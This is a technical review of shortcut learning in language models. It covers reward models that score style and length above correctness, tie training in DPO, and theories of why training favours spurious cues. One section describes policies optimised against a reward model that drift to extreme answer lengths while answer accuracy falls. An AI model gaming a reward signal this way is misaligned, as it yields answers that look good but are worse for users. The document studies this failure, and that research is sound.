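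The results with random words complicate this conclusion, because those words keep the same sequence of parts of speech. A model that relied on the sequence alone should still have answered correctly. But accuracy fell to between 13% and 24%, so the cue must have included some of the wording or its fluency. The researchers acknowledge that syntax and meaning are hard to separate completely.

The loss from switching templates is also ambiguous. The researchers wrote every template as a neutral statement that two things are related, to avoid giving away the kind of fact. A prompt about a person therefore doesn't specify whether the answer should be a birthplace, an occupation or a native language. The template may be the only clue to which one is wanted, and a model that uses it is partly making up for an incomplete question.

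The researchers then tested released models with instruction templates from FlanV2, a public training dataset. On a sentiment task, replacing words with synonyms gave these results:

| Model | Own template | Other template |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85% | 48% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33% | 33% |

These drops are weak evidence of a shortcut. The researchers did not know which templates went with which examples in training, so they counted a template as an example's own if the model answered correctly with it, and as foreign if the model failed. A template that fails in its original wording is likely to fail with synonyms too, whatever the reason. Only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on these data, and its accuracy with random words was 15%. The evidence that released models have learned such a link is therefore weaker than the evidence from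 the fine-tuning experiment that models can learn one.

### How style enters a reward model's score

To learn from pairs of chosen and rejected answers, most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the two answers' scores into a probability:

p(chosen preferred) = exp(r_chosen) / (exp(r_chosen) + exp(r_rejected)) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Training minimises the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where r is an answer's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so any property more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones can help lower it.

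Answer length is one style cue that a reward model can learn from human preferences. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a finding by Singhal and colleagues that people chose the longer answer in 56% to 63% of pairs in open preference datasets. If a reward model's only input were which answer was longer, it would minimise its loss by scoring the longer answer higher by a margin whose logistic function, σ(margin), equals that percentage. The margin would be between ln(0.56/0.44) = 0.24 and ln(0.63/0.37) = 0.53, which would change the ranking of two answers only when their content scored similarly. But Singhal and colleagues found that training amplified the mild imbalance in the data into a strong correlation between length and score.

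*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a reward model scoring a longer wrong answer above a shorter correct one. The model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the explanation wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66.

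### Style against correctness

RM-Bench tests for this systematically. It has 1,327 prompts on chat, code, maths and safety, each with a good answer and a bad one. In chat, code and maths, the bad answer contains an error. In safety, it either gives harmful information or refuses a harmless request. GPT-4o rewrote each answer in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing every version of the good answer with every version of the bad one gives nine comparisons, which fall into three groups:

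- **Easy:** the good answer has the more elaborate style.
- **Normal:** both answers have the same style.
- **Hard:** the bad answer has the more elaborate style.

A model that ignored style would do about equally well on all three. The table shows accuracy for four of the 20 best models in the original study and for a later model that Wang and colleagues trained on a public preference dataset. Guessing would give 50%.

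| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT | 88.4% | 66.5% | 33.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B (2026) | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |

Thirteen of the original 20 models scored below 50% on the Hard comparisons. Skywork, the best model overall, scored 28.4% on Hard maths and 30.7% on Hard code. SOLAR shows the opposite pattern and seems to favour plainer answers.

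Skywork's accuracy corresponds to log odds of 1.08 when the answers match in style, 2.09 when style favours the good answer and −0.14 when it favours the bad one. As a rough estimate, style therefore shifts the log odds by 1.0 to 1.2 in either direction, about as much as the difference in content does.

Some of that effect may still come from content. GPT-4o made the concise answers by summarising the detailed ones, and in chat this cut the average good answer from 351 tokens (words or word pieces) to 40. A reward model that prefers the detailed version may be rewarding useful information that the summary left out, as with the warning about wool.

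In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 pairs of answers that differed only in whether they used Markdown. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate components, to find the ten components that responded most strongly and consistently to the Markdown. Switching these off in six reward models raised Hard accuracy by 7.3 points on average, lowered Easy accuracy by 5.1 and changed Normal accuracy by only about 1 point, which shows that the models had been using the formatting.

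The average gap between Normal and Hard fell from 28 points to about 20. The 500 pairs did not isolate length, so it may account for much of the remaining gap. Tone can also matter. Skywork's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0% when Sun and colleagues added small marks of politeness to rejected answers.

### When longer answers score lower

Reward models sometimes favour shorter responses. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained several reward models on solutions to maths problems, grouped the preferred test solutions by length, and averaged the scores in each group. The standard reward model and two alternatives tended to score longer solutions clearly lower. The researchers designed their own model, CausalRM, to ignore features such as length, and its average scores were nearly constant, with a standard deviation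 of 0.03 across the groups.

This suggests that the direction of a length preference depends on the training data, but the measurement compares scores across prompts, and these are not directly comparable. The Bradley–Terry loss compares only answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Longer solutions probably belong to harder problems, so their lower scores may reflect difficulty rather than length. Comparing long and short correct solutions to the same problem would control for difficulty.

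The researchers also planted a cue by putting the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones. If the two additions were independent, the chosen answer had the phrase in 94% of the pairs where only one answer did. On test pairs where the phrase was equally common in both kinds of answer, a standard reward model averaged 59.2%, compared with 70.6% for one trained and tested without the planted phrase. The first model also started from a language model already trained to use the phrase, so the preference pairs may not account for the whole difference.

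### Why more of the same data does not help

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) works out when preference training gives weight to style. It studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same loss but scores an answer as β log(π/π_ref), where π is the model's probability of giving the answer, π_ref is that probability before DPO training, and β controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point.

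Their analysis assumes that the score is a weighted sum of features and that score differences are small. Take one content feature and one style feature, each scaled so that its squared difference between chosen and rejected answers averages 1. Let c and s be the average leads of chosen answers in content and style, and let ρ be the average product of the two differences. Their general solution then reduces to

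content weight = (2/β) · (c − ρs) / (1 − ρ²)

style weight = (2/β) · (s − ρc) / (1 − ρ²)

Some made-up numbers show what this implies. The weights are in units of 2/β.

| Chosen answers are | c | s | ρ | Content weight | Style weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer than their content explains | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| No longer on average, though length goes with content | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.52 | −0.10 |
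| Exactly as long as their content explains | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0 |

Moya and colleagues call the direct effect of s "mean spurious bias" and the effect of ρ "correlation leakage". Leakage can create a style weight even when chosen answers have no more of the style feature on average than rejected ones, and that weight may be negative. The two effects can also cancel. For example, if length predicts preference only because longer answers contain more, a model that measures content perfectly gains no accuracy from length. Real reward models are far from perfect. They get only about 70% to 75% of RM-Bench's Normal comparisons right, so length can stand in for the content they miss.

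The leads c and s and the product ρ are properties of the data source. A larger sample from the same source gives more precise estimates of them but doesn't change them, so it cannot remove the style weight.

The proposed remedy is tie training, which adds pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in style, and picks the "winner" at random. The average loss on such a pair is lowest, at 0.69, when both answers get the same score. It rises to 1.13 when the scores differ by 2, so any weight on style increases the loss on these pairs. If a quarter of the training pairs are ties, and the variance in style is five times as high in ties as in ordinary pairs, then according to the theory the remaining style weight is at most 0.75/(0.75 + 0.25 × 5) = 37.5% of its original size.

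In one experiment, researchers trained a language model to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while features such as lobby size and the number of employees only correlated with the better choice in training.

| Training | Same correlation | Correlation suppressed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| DPO with ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

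The ties restored most of the lost accuracy without reducing accuracy on the original distribution. The experiment supports the mechanism, but lobby size is not a style feature, and the experimenters knew exactly which features were irrelevant. They leave tests on natural preference data to future work.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tie has no effect if the model already gives both answers the same score. Choosing the ties with the largest score differences achieved similar reductions with fewer ties than choosing at random.

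### Optimising against the score

Developers use reward models to train other language models, and this training can itself break the link between style and quality. A common method rewards high scores but penalises departures from the original model. Its ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref · exp(r/β)

Suppose the lengths of the original model's answers follow a bell curve and, all else equal, the score rises by 0.4 for each standard deviation of extra length. The formula then moves the average length up by 0.4/β standard deviations. With β = 0.1, the average moves up by four standard deviations, to a length that fewer than one in 30,000 of the original answers reached.

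The reward model learned from comparisons between answers of ordinary length. People who prefer 300 words to 200 may not prefer 3,000 to 300, but the training data contain few such comparisons, so the model extrapolates when it scores very long answers. Here, optimising against the reward model produces the new distribution (premise 3), even if users keep asking the same questions.

Yang and colleagues trained a language model on maths problems against each reward model and tracked both the predicted reward and the accuracy of the final answers. With InfoRM, one of the alternatives to the standard reward model, the two diverged sharply, and average accuracy on two test sets fell from 66.9% to 48.0%. This drop was hard to predict from accuracy on preference pairs, where InfoRM (66.1%) was close to the standard model (67.9%). Training against the standard model left answer accuracy at 67.8%.

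The researchers consider length sensitivity a plausible contributor, but they did not show that it caused the fall. Showing this would require repeating the training with a reward model that differed only in how it treated length.

### Is style part of what people want?

One objection is that people like some length and formatting. Headings make a long answer easier to use, and a fuller explanation may be worth reading. If a reward model is meant to predict what people prefer, a feature that influences their choice is part of the target, and removing it makes the model less accurate.

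Moya and colleagues accept that style may influence the people who compare answers. They call it spurious because, by design, it should not determine how the model behaves in use. That is a decision about the model's purpose, which cannot be settled with preference data. Their theory also assumes that people's preferences stay the same when only the style changes, and the objection is that this assumption is false. If people prefer the formatted version of two otherwise identical answers, labelling the pair a tie trains the model to ignore a real preference.

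The objection is weaker when the better-looking answer is wrong. Someone who prefers headings when both answers are correct may not prefer a wrong answer that has them, and Skywork's 28.4% on Hard maths is hard to defend as a matter of taste. A preference for moderate length also doesn't justify rewarding the extreme lengths that optimisation can produce.

In a discussion of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the work by Moya and colleagues, a commenter imagined raters who can judge only whether an answer looks good. A careful check tracks real quality better than a glance, so if developers build ties from answers that look equally good after a careful check, training reduces the weight on whatever impresses people only at a glance. A reply agreed, but added that ties cannot correct errors that the careful check misses.

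Making a model rely less on style lowers its accuracy when style and quality agree. Wang and colleagues gave some training pairs more weight than others, which raised the Gemma model's Hard accuracy from 42.4% to 56.6% but lowered its Easy accuracy from 87.6% to 73.6%. Part of that drop was deliberate, because they explicitly designed their method to produce worse results on Easy comparisons.

Researchers could directly test how much weight on style is too much by showing people pairs of answers with the same content in different styles. If people chose the formatted version 60% of the time, a reward lead of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 for that version would match their preference, and only a larger lead would be a bias. RM-Bench cannot provide this comparison because its annotators checked whether the answers were correct, not which style they preferred.

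## Why training favours a non-robust feature

A model may rely on a cue because it adds information, as in the example where the cue was right 90% of the time and the meaning was right 80% of the time. Explaining this case doesn't require a theory of training, because any learner that aims for accuracy on the training distribution should use the cue.

The harder case is one where a robust feature determines the label completely. If s(x) is that feature, then

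p_train(y | x) = p_train(y | s(x)) = p_test(y | x)

so the best predictor for the training data is also the best one for the new data. Yet the cues that networks use in such tasks often predict the label less well than the robust feature does, as *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* notes. The explanation has to come from how training selects one rule among the many that fit the data.

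### Simplicity bias

One theory is that training settles on the simplest feature that predicts the labels. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. Each feature in the paper is a single number. In a linear feature, positive examples lie above 0.1 and negative ones below −0.1, so one cut separates them. In a k-slab feature, the labels alternate over k bands, so the boundary needs k − 1 pieces. Both kinds of feature predict the label perfectly.

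Several types of network trained on data with one linear feature and many 5-slab features relied only on the linear feature. Shuffling its values among the test examples, which broke its link to the label, reduced accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the slab features at once did not change accuracy, even in a dataset with 249 of them. Networks trained without the linear feature learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy, so the slabs were not too hard for them to learn.

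Images gave the same result. Each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph, with 0 always paired with a car and 1 with a truck. The networks used the digit and ignored the photograph, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

This preference can lower accuracy on the training distribution. Shah and colleagues trained networks on data that combined a noisy linear feature, which could predict only 95% of labels, with 7-slab features that predicted all of them. The networks used only the linear feature and reached a test accuracy of 94% to 95%. A wide search over training settings did not improve their accuracy.

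Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that the cues in real data are simple. This is plausible for lexical cues. A weighted sum of word counts can detect "never", but no weighted sum can separate "is great" and "isn't disappointing" from "is disappointing" and "isn't great", because the sentiment depends on how the two words combine.

### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation is a mechanism that could produce simplicity bias. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) coined the term in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* for how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) worked out the theory for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, in *Gradient Starvation*.

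With cross-entropy loss, an example changes the parameters in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. With two labels, p starts near 0.5. Once a quickly learned cue has raised p to 0.99, 1 − p has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, so the example contributes only one-fiftieth as much to learning any of its features, including the robust one. Only examples where the cue misleads keep their full influence, and there may be few of those.

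Pezeshki and colleagues define starvation through the trained model's response to each feature, z. Feature i starves feature j if

dz_j / d(s_i²) < 0

where s_i is the strength of feature i in the network at the start of training. In other words, making one feature stronger reduces what the network learns about the other. They prove that this happens when the network's learning of two features is linked and feature i is the stronger.

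Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large outputs so that even well-classified examples keep contributing to training. They tested it on the coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues.

| Images | Standard training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 91.1% | 70.0% |
| Test images, colour reversed | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| Reversed colour only, no digit | 9.4% | 9.4% |

The last row shows that both networks had learned the colour cue, but the second had also learned enough about shape to outweigh it. Pezeshki and colleagues compare this to learning from a chess book with red arrows marking the best moves, where learning to follow the arrows is harmless as long as the reader also learns chess.

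This evidence for the harder case is weaker than it looks. A quarter of the labels in this dataset are wrong, so colour adds real information, and the second network's training accuracy was 21 points lower. The researchers also tuned the penalty with access to the test data, which a developer would not have.

### Geometric skew: a worked example

Both theories apply only if the cue is simpler or stronger than the robust feature. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) removed that advantage in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*. In their tasks, a linear boundary on the robust feature predicts the label perfectly, while the cue takes only two values and is sometimes wrong, but models still came to rely on the cue.

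Their explanation starts from the maximum-margin classifier, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Gradient descent on cross-entropy moves a linear classifier towards this solution if a linear boundary can separate the labels.

A linear classifier can predict the label from the sign of w₁m + w₂c, where m is a robust feature and c is a cue equal to +1 or −1. If m is also always +1 or −1, the maximum-margin classifier gives the cue no weight, even if the cue agrees with the label in almost every example. This is because the margin depends on where the examples lie, not on how many lie at each point.

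In real data some examples are harder than others. Suppose that among positive examples whose cue agrees with the label, m goes as low as 0.5, but among those whose cue conflicts it never falls below 2. The negative examples are mirror images. The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest √(w₁² + w₂²) for which every example scores at least 1 on the correct side:

0.5w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1

2w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1

A classifier that ignores the cue needs w₁ = 2, which puts the nearest example at a distance of 1/2 from the boundary. The best solution, w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0.6, doubles that distance to 1.

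| Positive example | m | c | Score, ignoring the cue | Score, maximum margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest with an agreeing cue | 0.5 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hardest with a conflicting cue | 2 | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| New example, hard and conflicting | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | −0.2 |

The maximum-margin classifier labels every training example correctly but gets the new example wrong. It misclassifies any example with a conflicting cue and an m below 0.75, although m alone would give the right label.

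The conflicting examples are easier here simply because they are rare. If one example in 100 is hard, 990 agreeing examples will include about ten hard ones, while ten conflicting examples have a 90% chance of including none. Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance a geometric skew. They measure it by the weight needed to classify the conflicting examples without the cue, divided by the weight needed to classify all examples that way. In the worked example this ratio r is 0.5/2 = 0.25. For a cue of ±1, they prove that

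1 − 2√r ≤ w₂ ≤ 1/r − 1

As conflicting examples become rarer, r approaches 0 and the lower limit on the cue's weight approaches 1. The theorem assumes, without proof, that larger datasets need larger weights. The paper reports this pattern in images of digits and in CIFAR-10 photographs, and suggests that it may arise because larger samples contain more hard examples.

### Statistical skew

A cue can also get weight when m is always +1 or −1, because training stops before it reaches the maximum-margin solution. Suppose the cue agrees with the label in a fraction p = 0.9 of examples. At the start of training, all examples have about the same influence, so the cue's weight grows 2p − 1 = 0.8 times as fast as the robust feature's.

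Nagarajan and colleagues analyse what happens next using an exponential loss, which behaves much like cross-entropy. In this example, the cue's weight levels off at ½ ln(0.9/0.1) = 1.10, while the robust feature's weight keeps growing, roughly as ln(0.6t) after training time t. The cue's weight is 17% of the robust feature's at t = 1,000 and still 8% at t = 1,000,000. If p were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the cue would get no weight.

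To isolate this effect in neural networks, they made two copies of each image, one with an agreeing cue and one with a conflicting cue, so that neither skew was present. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the conflicting ones 10 to 1. Duplication adds no new points, so the geometry stayed the same. Networks trained on the duplicated data were more easily misled when the cue changed, on both digits and CIFAR-10.

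Nagarajan and colleagues also prove that linear classifiers on these easy tasks do not rely on the cue when neither skew is present. They expect this reliance to have further causes in harder tasks and deeper networks.

### Easy to extract or good at predicting

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how often it gives the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They measured a network's reliance on a feature and subtracted the reliance of the best possible classifier. Using a feature that adds information therefore counts as bias only when the network relies on it more than the data justify.

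In one study's artificial data, the robust feature was right 90% of the time. Networks relied more on a second, equally predictive cue if its values were larger. When the difference in scale was large enough, they relied more on the second cue even if it was right only 85% of the time, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. In images where the colours of a circle and a square carried the two features, a standard image network relied more on the circle's colour when the circle was four times as large as the square, even when the circle's colour was the worse predictor.

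Their analysis of a very wide two-layer network finds that the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a·μ, where a is the feature's scale and μ is the distance from zero of the feature's average for each label. A more predictive feature has a larger μ. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28 and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the worse predictor once its scale is more than 1.24 times as large. The analysis uses several approximations and gives the direction of the bias, not its size.

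A cue's availability and its correlation with the label are hard to separate outside artificial data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that measured availability rose with correlation. The paper's measure could also miss a cue when the network learned another one sooner. In a set of bird photographs, for example, most of the birds were land birds, and this imbalance itself became a shortcut.

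Cues in text are not always easier to extract than the intended feature. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) trained small classifiers on GPT-2's internal activity to recognise either a cue or the intended feature, and measured how much information each classifier needed. Across six sentiment tasks, recognising the cue took between 0.19 and 5.64 times as much information as recognising the intended feature. The paper's overall result, that reinforcement learning fine-tuning favours features that are easier to extract, extends the idea of availability to models trained by reward.

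### How far the theories fit a pretrained transformer

Each theory rests on a setting much simpler than a language model.

| Theory | What the proofs assume | Fit to a fine-tuned transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity bias | One hidden layer; one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and noise | Pre-training changes which features are simple |
| Gradient starvation | A network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its parameters; two labels; two features | The loss is usually the same, but many features interact |
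| Geometric and statistical skews | A linear classifier on fixed features; a perfect robust feature | Close if developers retrain only the last layer, looser if they train the whole model |
| Availability | A very wide two-layer network; two features | Scale is hard to define for a feature such as negation |

Pre-training matters most when the robust feature fully predicts the label. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) argues that, in this case, learning to fill in hidden words reduces simplicity bias. If the hidden word is a cue, the model has to guess it from the rest of the sentence, so its guess carries information from the robust feature. A model that uses this guess in fine-tuning relies partly on the robust feature. The argument uses a toy example, and BERT's results on HANS show that pre-training does not remove the problem.

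A set of experiments from 2026 measured which of two features a pretrained transformer learns when they always occur together in the fine-tuning texts. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, on such texts. For example, one category contained code with Spanish text and the other contained English prose. When they tested the model on Spanish prose and English code, they found that it had learned the language feature.

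They ran 1,326 such contests among 37 features and gave each feature a single number, its feature strength, similar to a chess rating. The difference between two features' strengths predicted the winner in 92.4% of the pairs not used to calculate the strengths. Language was among the strongest features, while lying and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) were among the weakest. Language models wrote most of the texts and ran most of the experiments, and the researchers thought at least one of their conclusions was probably wrong.

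They also trained linear classifiers on the model's frozen activations, which is close to the setting of the skew theory. For these classifiers, a feature's strength depended largely on how far it shifted the average activation, a property similar to scale in the work of Hermann and colleagues. This relation was much weaker under full fine-tuning, and feature strengths in the linear classifiers correlated only weakly with those in the fine-tuned models. A theory of linear classifiers on fixed features is therefore a poor guide to which cue a fully fine-tuned model will learn. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned model towards it, but none of the four theories covers instructions.

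### Does the training objective matter?

All the classifiers so far are discriminative, meaning they learn p(y | x), the probability of a label given the input. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of the input given each label, and picks the label with the highest p(x | y) · p(y). For text, developers can put the label before the text, train a language model to predict the words, and check which label makes a new text most probable.

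Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that a generative objective prevents gradient starvation. A discriminative model can stop learning once a cue predicts the label, but a generative one has to account for the whole input. They trained both kinds from scratch on four image datasets and on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not. For each dataset they measured either accuracy on data from a new source or worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any combination of label and cue. The generative classifiers did best on all five. On photographs of birds against misleading backgrounds, worst-group accuracy rose from 32.2% with discriminative training to 79.4% with generative training.

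Their measurements on CivilComments are consistent with the starvation account. The influence of examples that fit the cue quickly vanished in the discriminative model. In the generative model, influence stayed similar for examples that fit the cue and those that didn't, and rose slightly over training.

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, a study from Amazon. They compared two small networks of similar size (17,410 and 18,440 parameters) on artificial data with a cue that matched the label 90% of the time. The generative network had lower worst-group accuracy, and adding noise features reduced it almost to chance. They then had a language model rewrite film reviews so that 90% of positive ones were in Gen Z slang and 90% of negative ones were in Shakespearean English. A generative GPT-2 and a discriminative BERT both scored about 90% overall,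 but worst-group accuracy was close to zero for GPT-2 and about 27% for BERT.

Both teams used CivilComments and got nearly opposite results. The table gives average accuracy and then worst-group accuracy. The figures from Kasa and colleagues are for the largest models they trained from scratch.

| Training | Li and colleagues | Kasa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the label only | 91.4% / 35.7% | 91.9% / 42.2% |
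| Predict the text, then the label | 91.7% / 35.4% | 92.1% / 54.0% |
| Predict the text given the label | 79.8% / 61.4% | 90.0% / 36.7% |

The most likely reason is that the teams used different metrics to choose which version of a model to keep. Li and colleagues used an accuracy that gives both labels equal weight. Kasa and colleagues used weighted F1, which weights each label by how common it is, and most comments are not toxic. For example, their smallest generative model had an average accuracy of 88.6%, a weighted F1 of 0.833 and a worst-group accuracy of zero. A program that labelled every comment non-toxic would get exactly these figures if 88.6% of the comments were non-toxic. The model therefore probably scored zero because it flagged nothing, which is not evidence that it relied on a demographic cue.

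The generative classifier of Li and colleagues probably flags many more comments as toxic than the discriminative one does. That would lower its average accuracy and raise its accuracy on toxic comments, where the worst groups are likely to be. This may not fully explain the result, because across many training runs they also found that generative classifiers had higher worst-group accuracy at a given average accuracy. Comparing the two kinds of classifier at the same flagging rate would help show how much of the difference it explains.

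The choice of model version is a less convincing explanation for the film reviews, where neither label is rare. In these reviews, the cue is a Shakespearean style that runs through the whole text. A generative classifier adds up evidence from every word, so if each of 25 Shakespearean words favours "negative" with a log-odds of 0.1, together they contribute 2.5, which can outweigh the one word that expresses the opinion. A perfect model would count the style only once, because after a few such words the style of the rest is expected under either label. How much a generative classifier relies on a cue may therefore depend on how well it models the text.

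The generative approach also had an advantage on artificial data. Li and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis, a generative method that fits a bell curve to the data for each label, on data that nearly matched its assumptions. Kasa and colleagues object that this favours the generative side, and their own generative network had to learn the distributions by gradient descent. However, when Li and colleagues made the robust feature noisier, the discriminative method did better both in and out of distribution.

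### Variety in the training data

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) changed the data instead of the objective. They trained small transformers from scratch to continue patterns of arbitrary tokens. Each prompt showed one complete example, either ABA or ABB, followed by the first two tokens of another, and the model had to supply the third. After "cat dog dog, sun moon", the answer is "moon".

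To plant a cue, they restricted some tokens to one role in training, so that each of these tokens appeared only as A or only as B. They called the share of restricted tokens the role-token bias. At 100%, a model can identify the pattern from the third token alone, without comparing it with the first two. At test time, they swapped the roles.

With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two patterns, models trained without the bias answered new prompts correctly. Models trained at 100% bias answered correctly when the tokens kept their usual roles but failed when the roles were reversed. Models trained with larger vocabularies passed the reversed test at every level of bias, including 100%. Networks without attention behaved similarly and scored perfectly with a vocabulary of 10,000, so the effect does not depend on the transformer architecture.

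A separate experiment without the planted cue tested whether a model represented the pattern internally. The researchers replaced the model's internal signal for ABA with the one for ABB, or the reverse, and counted how often its answer changed to match. When models first became accurate, the answer changed in 5% of cases with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two patterns, but in nearly all cases with 500 tokens or more. Using ten patterns with 100 tokens raised the rate to 95%. Much longer training on the small vocabularies also raised it, so a model can answer correctly by a statistical rule long before it learns the pattern.

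At 100% bias, no training example contradicted the cue, whatever the vocabulary size. Variety therefore had an effect that more examples from the same narrow source would not be expected to have. Simplicity bias may explain this, although Li and Webb did not test this explanation. Using the cue means memorising a role for every token, which is easy for 100 tokens but hard for 10,000. Comparing the tokens is a single rule that works for any vocabulary, so a larger vocabulary makes the cue more complex but not the robust rule.

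If this is right, variety in the training data should help most against cues that consist of many separate associations, such as names that go with particular labels. It should help less against a cue like "never" or "the answer is in the first sentence", which stays just as simple however much the other words vary. To counter cues like these, the data would need examples in which the cue points to the wrong label, including enough hard ones to remove the geometric skew.

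## What happens when the cue is removed

If a model fails because it relies on a cue, weakening that reliance should fix the failure. Researchers try to weaken it by changing the training data, the loss or the inputs at test time, and each attempt tests the claim that the reliance causes the failure (premise 4).

*Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) compares models trained on versions of MNLI that differ in how many examples fit an artificial cue. As that share fell from 90% to 80%, 70% and 60%, accuracy on examples where the cue misleads rose from 61.7% to 70.4%, 75.5% and 78.5%. Accuracy on the original test set stayed at about 84%, so general improvement at the task does not explain the gain.

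Results with natural cues are harder to interpret. Most methods for removing a cue also change which examples a model learns most from, so part of an improvement may come from extra training on a rare kind of sentence. If accuracy doesn't improve, the model may still be using the cue, may have switched to another, or may be failing for an unrelated reason. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021), for example, reports low HANS scores for a classifier meant to resist such cues. It attributes these scores to the training pairs, which often shared only one or two words out of 20 or 30, while HANS pairs share nearly all of them.

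### Counterfactual data

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to edit texts until the correct label changed. For film reviews, the workers had to reverse the sentiment, keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in a reviewer's comment about scenes in a sports film, and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

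Training on both versions of each review breaks the link between the label and every word the workers did not change, because each of those words now appears equally often with both labels. A linear classifier trained on the original reviews treated "romantic" as a sign of a positive review and "horror" as a sign of a negative one, but a classifier trained on both versions did not.

The table compares training sets of equal size. The linear classifier works from word counts.

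| Training reviews | Linear, original test | Linear, revised test | BERT, original test | BERT, revised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 revised | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The gains on revised reviews are probably inflated, because the same pool of workers revised both the training and test reviews, and a model can also gain by learning their editing habits. Such habits exist, since a BERT model trained to tell original reviews from revised ones was right 77.3% of the time. Text from other sources makes a better test. The mixed training set raised BERT's accuracy by 5.1 points on Amazon reviews, 3.6 on tweets and 4.1 on Yelp reviews, and it helped in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and source.

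For natural language inference (NLI), workers edited either the premise or the hypothesis of SNLI pairs. Adding the edited pairs to BERT's training data, with the total held at 8,300, raised its accuracy by 20 points on pairs with a revised premise (from 44.6% to 64.6%) but by only 3.5 points on pairs with a revised hypothesis. We would expect this if the original model relied on cues in the hypothesis, because those cues mislead once the premise has changed.

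Counterfactual data augmentation depends on how thoroughly people edit. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses cases where a text has several robust features and workers change only some of them. If workers mostly swap adjectives, other evidence, such as "I watched it twice", stays in both versions and looks uninformative in training. Larger edits may help. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) found that training on larger, machine-written edits gave better results than training on crowd workers' revisions on most tests from other sources, though not on test reviews that people had edited.

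### Weighting by group

Developers can also keep the data and change the objective. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided MNLI into six groups, one for each combination of label and presence or absence of a negation word. The smallest, entailments with a negation, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. Standard training can neglect so small a group because it hardly affects the average loss. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

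θ* = arg min max_g (1/N_g) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ), with the sum over the N_g examples in group g

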